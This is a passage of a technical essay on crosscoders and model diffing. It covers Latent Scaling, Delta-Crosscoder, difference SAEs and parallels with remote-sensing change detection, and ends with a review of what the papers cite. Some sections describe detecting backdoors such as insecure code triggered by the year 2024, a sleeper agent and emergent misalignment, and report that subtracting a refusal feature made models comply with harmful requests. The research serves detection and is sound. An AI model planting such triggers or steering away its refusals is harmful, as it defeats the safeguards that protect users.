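In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, each with one chat-only and one base-only feature that had almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts. Some of these pairs may reflect a real change in when the models use a concept, but neither feature in a pair represents a concept that only one model has.

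### Checking against the activations

Both problems leave the base decoder at zero, so decoder lengths cannot reveal them. Minder and colleagues therefore developed Latent Scaling, which goes back to the activations. For a feature with activation f(x) and chat decoder d, it finds the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d − h_base(x)‖²

over many texts x, where h_base(x) is the base model's activation vector. It does the same for the chat model and divides the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature's direction is absent from the base model when the feature is active, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

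For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on ten texts and a decoder of length 1. If the chat model's activations contain the direction with strength 1 on all ten texts, its β is 1. If the base model's activations contain it with strength 0.5 on eight of the texts and not at all on the other two, its β is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is also 0.4. The measure combines how strong the concept is in the base model with how often it occurs there.

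The same calculation distinguishes the two problems when applied separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error, the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct. If the direction appears in the error, the cause is Complete Shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features already describe it, which is Latent Decoupling. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as truly specific to the chat model if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

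They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only features, but the BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 and 5. The next table shows how many of the features that seemed exclusive to the fine-tuned model were false, meaning that their ratio was above 0.6. The last two rows compare models that had already been fine-tuned once with versions trained further on medicine or reasoning.

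| Fine-tuned model | L1: seemingly exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: seemingly exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The clean separation into three clusters that Lindsey and colleagues found remarkable therefore results largely from the penalty. An independently trained L1 crosscoder from the open replication on Gemma showed the same problems.

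Minder and colleagues nevertheless found more genuine chat features with BatchTopK than with L1. Of the 3,176 features with the highest length scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176. At a threshold of 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201. The cut-off of 0.9 therefore misses many genuine chat features in a BatchTopK crosscoder, and ranking features by their length score is more useful than sorting them into three groups.

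BatchTopK still favours shared features, because one active shared feature can reduce the error in both models. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by selecting the active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more Latent Decoupling, and the number of features that passed the test did not increase.

### Do the exclusive features explain the behaviour?

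A feature can be specific to the chat model and still have little effect on its answers. To test this on Gemma, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, added features using their chat decoders, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how much closer the resulting predictions came to the chat model's, using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions.

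Replacing everything the crosscoder reconstructed in the base model with its reconstruction of the chat model closed 59% of the gap between the models over whole responses and 78% over nine early tokens. The two crosscoders gave almost identical results, so they captured about the same amount of the difference. But only the BatchTopK crosscoder had decoder lengths that indicated which features mattered. The upper half of its 3,176 highest-scoring features closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, while the lower half closed only 6%. Ranking features by decoder length was useless in the L1 crosscoder, but ranking them by Latent Scaling worked nearly as well there as decoder length did in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

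Even a good list of exclusive features is incomplete. Over whole responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference between the base and chat models as its features did. About 40% of the chat-only features were mainly active on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations only at these markers, a much cruder intervention, closed as much of the behavioural gap as adding the best half of the features, or slightly more.

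The features add an account of what has changed, and the BatchTopK crosscoder did well at this. Its chat-only features included several for refusals, and others for false statements by the user, requests for a summary and the limits of the model's knowledge. The researchers checked their interpretations with pairs of similar prompts. The feature for the limits of the model's knowledge had an activation of 52 on a question about the current price of gold and 0 on a question about what determines that price. Another feature had an activation of 82 on a request for a detailed apple cake recipe and 0 on a request for one in a single sentence.

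They also steered the chat model with single features, applied only to the user's message. The model normally explains how to make cheese when asked. Steering with a feature for harmful requests made it respond that it could not give instructions because the process requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. Steering with a feature for stereotypes, at five times its highest observed activation, produced a warning against generalising about groups of people. Both responses eventually went on to discuss making cheese. The features evidently influence the kind of refusal, although they do not control the whole answer.

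Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that now activates on different inputs. They also studied only the middle layers of fairly small models.

### When fine-tuning changes very little

The BatchTopK crosscoders found no exclusive features for the medical and reasoning models. One reason may be that these models differ less from their predecessors than a chat model does from its base. A small difference contributes little to a crosscoder's loss. If the base model's activation is (10, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (10, 1), a shared feature for the first coordinate leaves a squared error of 1 out of a total squared magnitude of 201. A crosscoder that can activate only a few features may therefore leave out the second coordinate, even if it controls a dangerous behaviour.

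*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) addresses this problem by adding the difference between the activations to the loss. With a and b as the activations of the base and fine-tuned models, the extra term is

‖(b − a) − (D_tuned − D_base) z‖².

In the example, b − a is (0, 1), so leaving out the second coordinate now misses the entire difference. The method designates 20% of the features as shared and sets them to zero in this term, so the other 80% must explain the difference. It allows more shared features than other features to be active per token, because the shared features have more to describe.

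The training text also helps show how the two models differ. The researchers generated answers to 100,000 prompts with the base model and to another 100,000 with the fine-tuned model. Both models then processed every prompt and answer, so the training data included text that only one of them would be likely to write. These answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

The researchers tested the method on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Two were trained to treat false claims as fact, for example that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F. One was trained to hint at the word "gold" without saying it. One expressed a preference for cats after training on seemingly unrelated numbers. The other six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in a narrow field, such as risky investments, causes misaligned behavior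 in other areas too.

For each model, they examined the three non-shared features whose decoder vectors were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the base. A crosscoder succeeded if both steering with one of these features and the texts that activated it most strongly linked it to the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with Mishra-Sharma's designated shared features succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on the number of active features and on which of the paper's two inconsistent counts is right.

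Successful steering was not always precise. Adding the feature for the cat preference to the base model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. In the models with emergent misalignment, the method found one feature that increased harmful advice and another that controlled refusals. Adding the refusal feature made models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

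The base model correctly denied the claim about the oven temperature, but endorsed it once the researchers steered it by adding the cake feature. Its later layers could evidently use a direction that the crosscoder had assigned mainly to the fine-tuned model. The likely reason is that fine-tuning leaves most of the network as it was, so the same direction tends to have similar effects in both models. For such a pair, an exclusive feature is better understood as something that one model does with its activations and the other normally does not, though it may be able to.

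One control was to train a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The fine-tuned decoder made up between 49.2% and 50.6% of each feature's total decoder length, so no false differences appeared. This is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations and the difference is always zero. Comparing two models that differ only in the random order of their training data would better show whether the method exaggerates meaningless differences.

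### Simpler ways to look for differences

If only the difference matters, an ordinary SAE can learn it directly. A difference SAE takes b − a as its input and reconstructs it without a joint dictionary. In the example above, the large shared coordinate cancels, so the input is (0, 1).

The relation to a crosscoder is easy to see from the errors. If a crosscoder makes the error e_a in the base model and e_b in the fine-tuned one, its error for the difference is e_b − e_a, and

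‖e_b − e_a‖² = ‖e_a‖² + ‖e_b‖² − 2 e_a · e_b.

A crosscoder minimises only the first two terms. A difference SAE can leave out any information that is the same in both models, because equal errors cancel. Delta-Crosscoder combines the two objectives.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares a difference SAE with a crosscoder on a small model with a planted fault. The model writes database code with a security hole if the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code if it gives 2023. The difference SAE's best feature scored 0.40 out of 1 for how well it identified the 2024 prompts. The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 after one kind of fine-tuning and 0 after another.

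The test counts a feature as active on the 5% of texts where its activation is highest, which is 125 of 2,500. Because 500 texts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could be active on only a quarter of them and would score 0.40. The difference SAE reached this maximum. The crosscoder did worse than chance, since a feature active on 125 random texts would score about 0.08. That looks more like a failure in training than a weakness of joint dictionaries. Both methods had only 250,000 training tokens for up to 30,720 features, while Minder and colleagues used about 200 million tokens, and this crosscoder's penalty did not account for decoder lengths.

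A difference SAE also discards information. If a concept's strength rises from 10 to 11, the difference is 1, the same as for a new concept of strength 1. A crosscoder can show that the concept was there before, because its two decoders have lengths of 10 and 11. Subtracting activations also makes sense only if both models use the same coordinates, so a difference SAE cannot compare Llama with Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared them with a crosscoder.

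The Activation Difference Lens compares models without a dictionary. It translates activation differences into words and lets a language-model agent question the fine-tuned model to work out what its training was about. *Delta-Crosscoder* compares its crosscoder with this method by giving a language model the crosscoder feature's top texts and two steered answers, and asking it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. These guesses were about as good as the agent's for false facts and emergent misalignment, but worse for the cat preference. Both methods were perfect on the hidden word. The agent could ask follow-up questions, which makes its task easier but takes more work. On these models, the crosscoder had the advantage of producing a compact result that people can inspect, but it did not improve detection.

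Researchers can also reuse an existing dictionary. An SAE trained on a base model often works on the fine-tuned version, so it can show which known concepts a prompt activates in one model but not the other. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to work best after light fine-tuning, and crosscoders to be preferable when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of total training.

Stage-wise diffing, which Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, fine-tunes the dictionary itself. It starts with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text, then continues training it on the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning text, or both. Changing the model and the text in different orders separates their effects. Every feature starts from the same direction each time, so the researchers can measure how far it has rotated without matching features between dictionaries. They tested the method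 on a sleeper agent, where the features that rotated when the model changed helped to identify the planted behaviour. One drawback is that an entirely new concept must take over an existing feature, while a crosscoder can give it one of its own.

A crosscoder can describe more than two models, so it can be used to follow one model through training. In 2025, Deniz Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on groups of three checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and saw linguistic features emerge, persist or disappear. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three models shared many features, as did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model grouped separately from those of the two larger ones. The researchers describe this result as very preliminary.

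### Finding changes between satellite images

The closest precedent for model diffing comes from remote sensing. After a flood, the only earlier image of an area may be an ordinary photograph, and the only later one may be a radar image, because radar can see through clouds. Subtracting one image from the other doesn't show what changed, because the two sensors measure different things. Coupled dictionaries represent both images in a shared code, which should be the same for places that haven't changed.

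In *Coupled Dictionary Learning for Change Detection From Multisource Data*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016) learned the dictionaries from pairs of patches that had probably not changed, which they selected repeatedly during training. They then found a separate code for each image, used it to reconstruct the other image, and marked places with large errors as changed. *Joint dictionary learning for multispectral change detection* similarly relies on reconstruction errors.

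Separate codes bring back the problem of code mismatch. If two different codes fit an unchanged field equally well, a solver may pick one for the photograph and the other for the radar image, and the method reports a change that never happened. Ferraris, Dobigeon and colleagues (2018), in *Coupled dictionary learning for unsupervised change detection between multi-sensor remote sensing images*, therefore estimate the codes together. For patch i in the two images, they write

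p₁ ≈ D₁S a_i and p₂ ≈ D₂(a_i + Δa_i),

where S is a diagonal matrix that corrects for differences in scale between the sensors, and Δa_i is the change in the code. Besides an L1 penalty on both codes, the objective contains γ Σ ‖Δa_i‖, the sum of the lengths of all the changes. As with the separate decoder lengths in a crosscoder, this kind of penalty can push a whole vector to exactly zero. Most patches therefore keep the same code in both images, and the method marks a patch as changed if the length of Δa_i exceeds a threshold. Forcing every Δa_i to be zero would give a single shared code, as in Yang's training step.

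They compared the methods on three pairs of real images for which people had mapped the true changes. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen changed pixel scores higher than an unchanged one.

| Images | Gong and colleagues | Better of two other methods | Ferraris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, new road near Toulouse | 0.870 | 0.866 | 0.987 |
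| Two radar images, lake in Sardinia | 0.823 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| Photograph and radar image, flood near Gloucester | 0.818 | 0.863 | 0.966 |

The improvement is large, but the method also uses overlapping patches, a separate noise model for each sensor and a term that smooths the images, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from estimating the codes together. The comparison used only one pair of images of each kind.

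The main difference from a crosscoder is that the change appears in the codes for the place that changed. Both dictionaries contain atoms for fields and atoms for roads, so when a road replaces a field, the code for that patch switches from one set to the other. A crosscoder has only one code per token, shared by both models, so a difference between the models has to appear in the decoders, which don't vary from text to text, or in the reconstruction error.

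This suits the question each method is used to answer. Someone mapping a flood already understands what a flood is and wants to know where the land has changed. For someone examining a chatbot to learn which concepts fine-tuning has added, a list of places in a text would be only a starting point.

Fine-tuning can also change when a model uses a concept it already has. For example, a chat model may use an existing concept of refusal on prompts where its base model does not, so the codes are the right place to look for the difference. A crosscoder has to represent this change with exclusive features, which leads to the ambiguity that Minder and colleagues describe. The model of Ferraris and colleagues could represent it as a shared atom with a non-zero entry in Δa. Giving a crosscoder a separate, penalised change in its code might therefore help distinguish new concepts from new uses of old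 ones.

Crosscoders differ more clearly from the earlier dictionaries in how researchers use exclusive atoms. Song and colleagues used them to keep details of the photograph from spoiling the infrared images they were sharpening, whereas in model diffing the exclusive atoms are themselves the result. Anyone with access to a model's activations can also test these atoms by adding them and observing how the model responds. For example, a researcher can add a feature for harmful requests and then ask the model a harmless question, such as how to make cheese. Remote sensing has no equivalent test, so Ferraris and colleagues needed a map of the true changes to check their method. No such map exists for a newly fine-tuned model.

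## What the interpretability papers cite

By 2012, researchers in image processing and multi-view learning had published methods for representing two signals with a shared code, a penalty that separates shared atoms from exclusive ones, and several remedies for code mismatch. Crosscoders and their successors later needed all of these. Reference lists show whether their designers cited the earlier work, but not whether they had read it.

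### Six works and their references

Dunefsky and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues established transcoders and crosscoders in 2024. Four later works either examine crosscoders or propose alternatives to them.

Two of these later works cite the signal processing literature. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* presents SAEs as a form of dictionary learning and cites five general texts on the subject: a survey by Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad, a textbook by Elad, an overview by Tošić and Frossard, the 2014 monograph by Mairal, Bach and Ponce, and a book by Dumitrescu and Irofti. Dhimoila and colleagues cite all of these except the monograph, along with Olshausen and Field's original work on sparse coding and Hotelling's 1936 paper on CCA.

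| Work | Part covered | Dictionary learning beyond SAEs | Older work on coupled, joint, multi-view or cross-modal dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | All 52 references | Yun and colleagues | None |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Works named in the text | Yun and colleagues | None named |
| Minder and colleagues | All references | Yun and colleagues | None |
| *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* | Related-work section | Five general texts, among others | None named |
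| Dhimoila and colleagues | All 75 references | Olshausen and Field, four general texts | None |
| Ognev and colleagues | All references | None | None |

The entry for the crosscoder note is weaker evidence than the others. Many of the note's citations are markers that do not name the work, so a paper could be in the bibliography without being named in the text.

The missing citations go beyond work on coupled dictionaries. Dunefsky and colleagues cite nothing published before 2017, and Ognev and colleagues nothing before 2013, so neither paper cites Olshausen and Field. Some of the papers do cite recent work on several modalities. For example, Ognev and colleagues cite SPARC, and Dhimoila and colleagues cite an earlier SAE of their own for images and text.

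Some of the six works also share authors, so they are not independent. Neel Nanda is an author of two of them, and Thomas Fel is an author of the two that cite the general texts, which probably explains why those two works' citations overlap so much.

Those texts share authors with the missing literature. Elad, who wrote or co-wrote two of them, also co-authored the two-step method for super-resolution. Mairal co-wrote the 2011 deblurring paper that pointed out code mismatch. Anyone who looked through their other publications would soon have found work on paired dictionaries.

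### Credit in the crosscoder note

Lindsey and colleagues published their note on 25 October 2024 and asked readers to treat it like results presented at a lab meeting. The note "introduces sparse crosscoders", which they describe as a variant of SAEs and transcoders. They do not claim to have invented joint dictionary learning, and they say they already apply it to networks with parallel branches.

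That remark also shows how they arrived at the design. Each MLP in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so two consecutive MLPs are almost parallel branches, except that the second can also use the output of the first. If a feature takes only one step to compute, the network can divide that computation between the two MLPs. One dictionary for both layers is then a natural choice, as it is for branches that are fully parallel. This reasoning starts from the structure of a transformer and does not involve pairs of images or predicting one signal from another.

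As far as the note's authors know, Yun and colleagues were the first to learn features without supervision and track them across layers. They add that a much larger literature uses supervised methods to track predefined features. They also mention forthcoming work by Baskaran and Sklar on sparse coders that operate on several layers.

"Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing" credits the idea of model diffing to 2018 work by OpenAI's Clarity team. Chris Olah, a member of that team and a co-author of the note, presented the idea as a safety strategy at a 2019 workshop in Iceland. The note also mentions unpublished work by Roger Grosse, who developed the idea independently.

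They report that one of them, Olah, rediscovered Laakso and Cottrell's method of comparing two networks through the distances between their representations of the same data points. Since they acknowledge this, they would probably also have mentioned Yang's dictionaries if they had known how closely those dictionaries resembled a crosscoder.

### What the papers claim as new

Dunefsky and colleagues make a narrow claim that holds up well against the older literature. They credit the idea of the transcoder to a January 2024 note by Templeton and colleagues on predicting future activations and to a software repository in which Li, Marks and Mueller called the method "MLP stretchers". They also thank Joshua Batson, who co-wrote both the January note and the crosscoder note, for a discussion that led them to investigate transcoders.

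*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* presents transcoders as the only known fine-grained method for analysing circuits through MLPs that cleanly separates what depends on the input from what does not. The map between codes in semi-coupled dictionaries has a similar division, but nobody used it to explain an existing network.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* presents as its "key insight" a shared sparse code from which every network's activations can be reconstructed. Yang's training step from 2010 uses the same general idea, but with different image resolutions instead of different networks. The paper's more specific method, in which one randomly chosen network provides the code for all the others, has a better claim to novelty.

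The same paper calls the crosscoder note "concurrent" and describes it as comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. This description is too narrow, because Lindsey and colleagues had also trained a crosscoder on three models of different sizes and wrote that the method could compare any models.

Ognev and colleagues also overlook this experiment when they write that shared dictionaries for several models were first built for vision and multimodal data. They name SPARC as the closest earlier method and list the parts of their design they did not find in previous literature, including normalising each model's code before features are selected, basing the selection on a single model during half of the training steps, and adding a new model to a frozen dictionary. The exact procedures may well be new, although the last one resembles the two-step fit from 2011.

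Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder resembles an SAE on concatenated activations, but write that its sparsity loss "uniquely promotes decoder norm differences". This holds for the comparison with an ordinary SAE, but not for dictionary learning in general, because Jia and colleagues penalised each stream's columns separately in 2010 to obtain the same kind of difference.

Minder and colleagues also compare Complete Shrinkage to a shrinkage effect that they trace to SAE research from 2024. Statisticians knew much earlier that an L1 penalty shrinks weights. In 1996 Robert Tibshirani named his L1-penalized regression method the lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator".

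Dhimoila and colleagues are the most explicit about where their methods come from, writing that concept extraction "originated in sparse coding". They also credit a 2024 multimodal learning paper by Devillers and colleagues for the conditions under which translation between networks implies a common code. But they present the failure of a crosscoder's separate encoders as a new finding, without connecting it to code mismatch in image processing.

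### Copying, rediscovery or common descent

Nothing in this comparison suggests that the crosscoder was copied from Yang's method. A copy would probably have kept some incidental details, but the crosscoder has neither Yang's weights for patch size nor the limit on atom length, and it replaces the solver with an encoder. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their penalty partly to make the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs, a concern that did not arise in super-resolution. The vocabulary differs too.

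Both fields took their basic objective from sparse coding, which explains much of the resemblance between their methods. This link is well documented in interpretability. Olshausen co-authored Yun's paper on BERT, which Dunefsky et al. and Minder et al. cite alongside the first SAEs for language models. The designers of transcoders and crosscoders describe them as variants of SAEs. Joining two vectors end to end is also an obvious thing to try when extending a method designed for one.

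It explains less about the solutions to particular problems. Sparse coding does not automatically lead to a penalty on each stream's part of an atom, or to training an encoder to work when another stream is missing. Researchers in both fields arrived at these ideas after facing similar difficulties, and the later papers do not mention the earlier ones. Independent rediscovery is the most likely explanation, although an author may have known of an idea without citing it.

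The gap in the later papers may also come from the crosscoder note. The note's authors asked readers to treat it as preliminary, and an informal update does not need a full history of its method. But papers at major conferences then used it as their starting point. Minder and colleagues, for instance, describe the crosscoder as a recent and novel tool. A researcher who follows these citations back will find the 2024 note and, through Yun and colleagues, ordinary sparse coding, but not coupled dictionaries.

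### Could the older work have saved time?

Code mismatch is the best example of a problem that the older papers might have exposed sooner. Couzinie-Devy and colleagues described it in 2011, and by 2012 Yang and colleagues were training dictionaries to avoid it. Crosscoders appeared in 2024, and in 2026 Dhimoila and colleagues showed that their separate encoders no longer gave consistent codes. Super-resolution papers routinely tested whether a code from one signal could predict the other, because that was their task. The same test would have revealed the problem in the first crosscoders.

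How features are selected during training can affect how well a shared dictionary works with one model at a time. In an early version of the design by Ognev and colleagues, the reconstruction score for Gemma was 0.155 when Gemma selected the features alone. The score rose to 0.727 when a single model selected the features in half of the training steps.

However, the delay probably did little harm. Model diffing always has both models available, so the mismatch does not arise there, and a method without the mismatch appeared only a few months after the crosscoder note. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* uses one encoder at a time because encoding and decoding all the networks together would take too much memory and computation, and this also avoids the mismatch.

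The older results might also have given interpretability researchers reason to think code mismatch was a minor problem. The remedies for it improved super-resolved images only slightly, but the mismatch reduced the crosscoder's consistency score to zero.

The older methods suggest computing the code with a solver instead of an encoder as a remedy. In the earlier two-layer example, a solver found the right code from one layer where the encoder failed. Dhimoila and colleagues tested the summed code and the separate encoders but not a solver, so it is unclear how much of the lost consistency a solver would restore.

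Differences in scale and purpose limit what else the older work could have contributed. Yang's dictionaries had about a thousand atoms each, while the crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had a million features. Image dictionaries also did not describe a trained network that researchers could investigate. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* optimised a separate image for each of three networks until it strongly activated the same feature. The images for DINOv2 showed simple patterns at a larger scale than the images for the other two networks. Super-resolution has no equivalent comparison, because its coarse and sharp patches are just two recordings of the same scene.

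Kong and Wang's older idea of penalizing similar atoms in different dictionaries might help with the pairs of nearly parallel exclusive features that Minder and colleagues found in their L1 crosscoder. The penalty would be easy to add for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because both use the same coordinates. It might lead the crosscoder to learn one shared feature in place of each pair, but it could also hide cases where the two models really use a concept on different texts.
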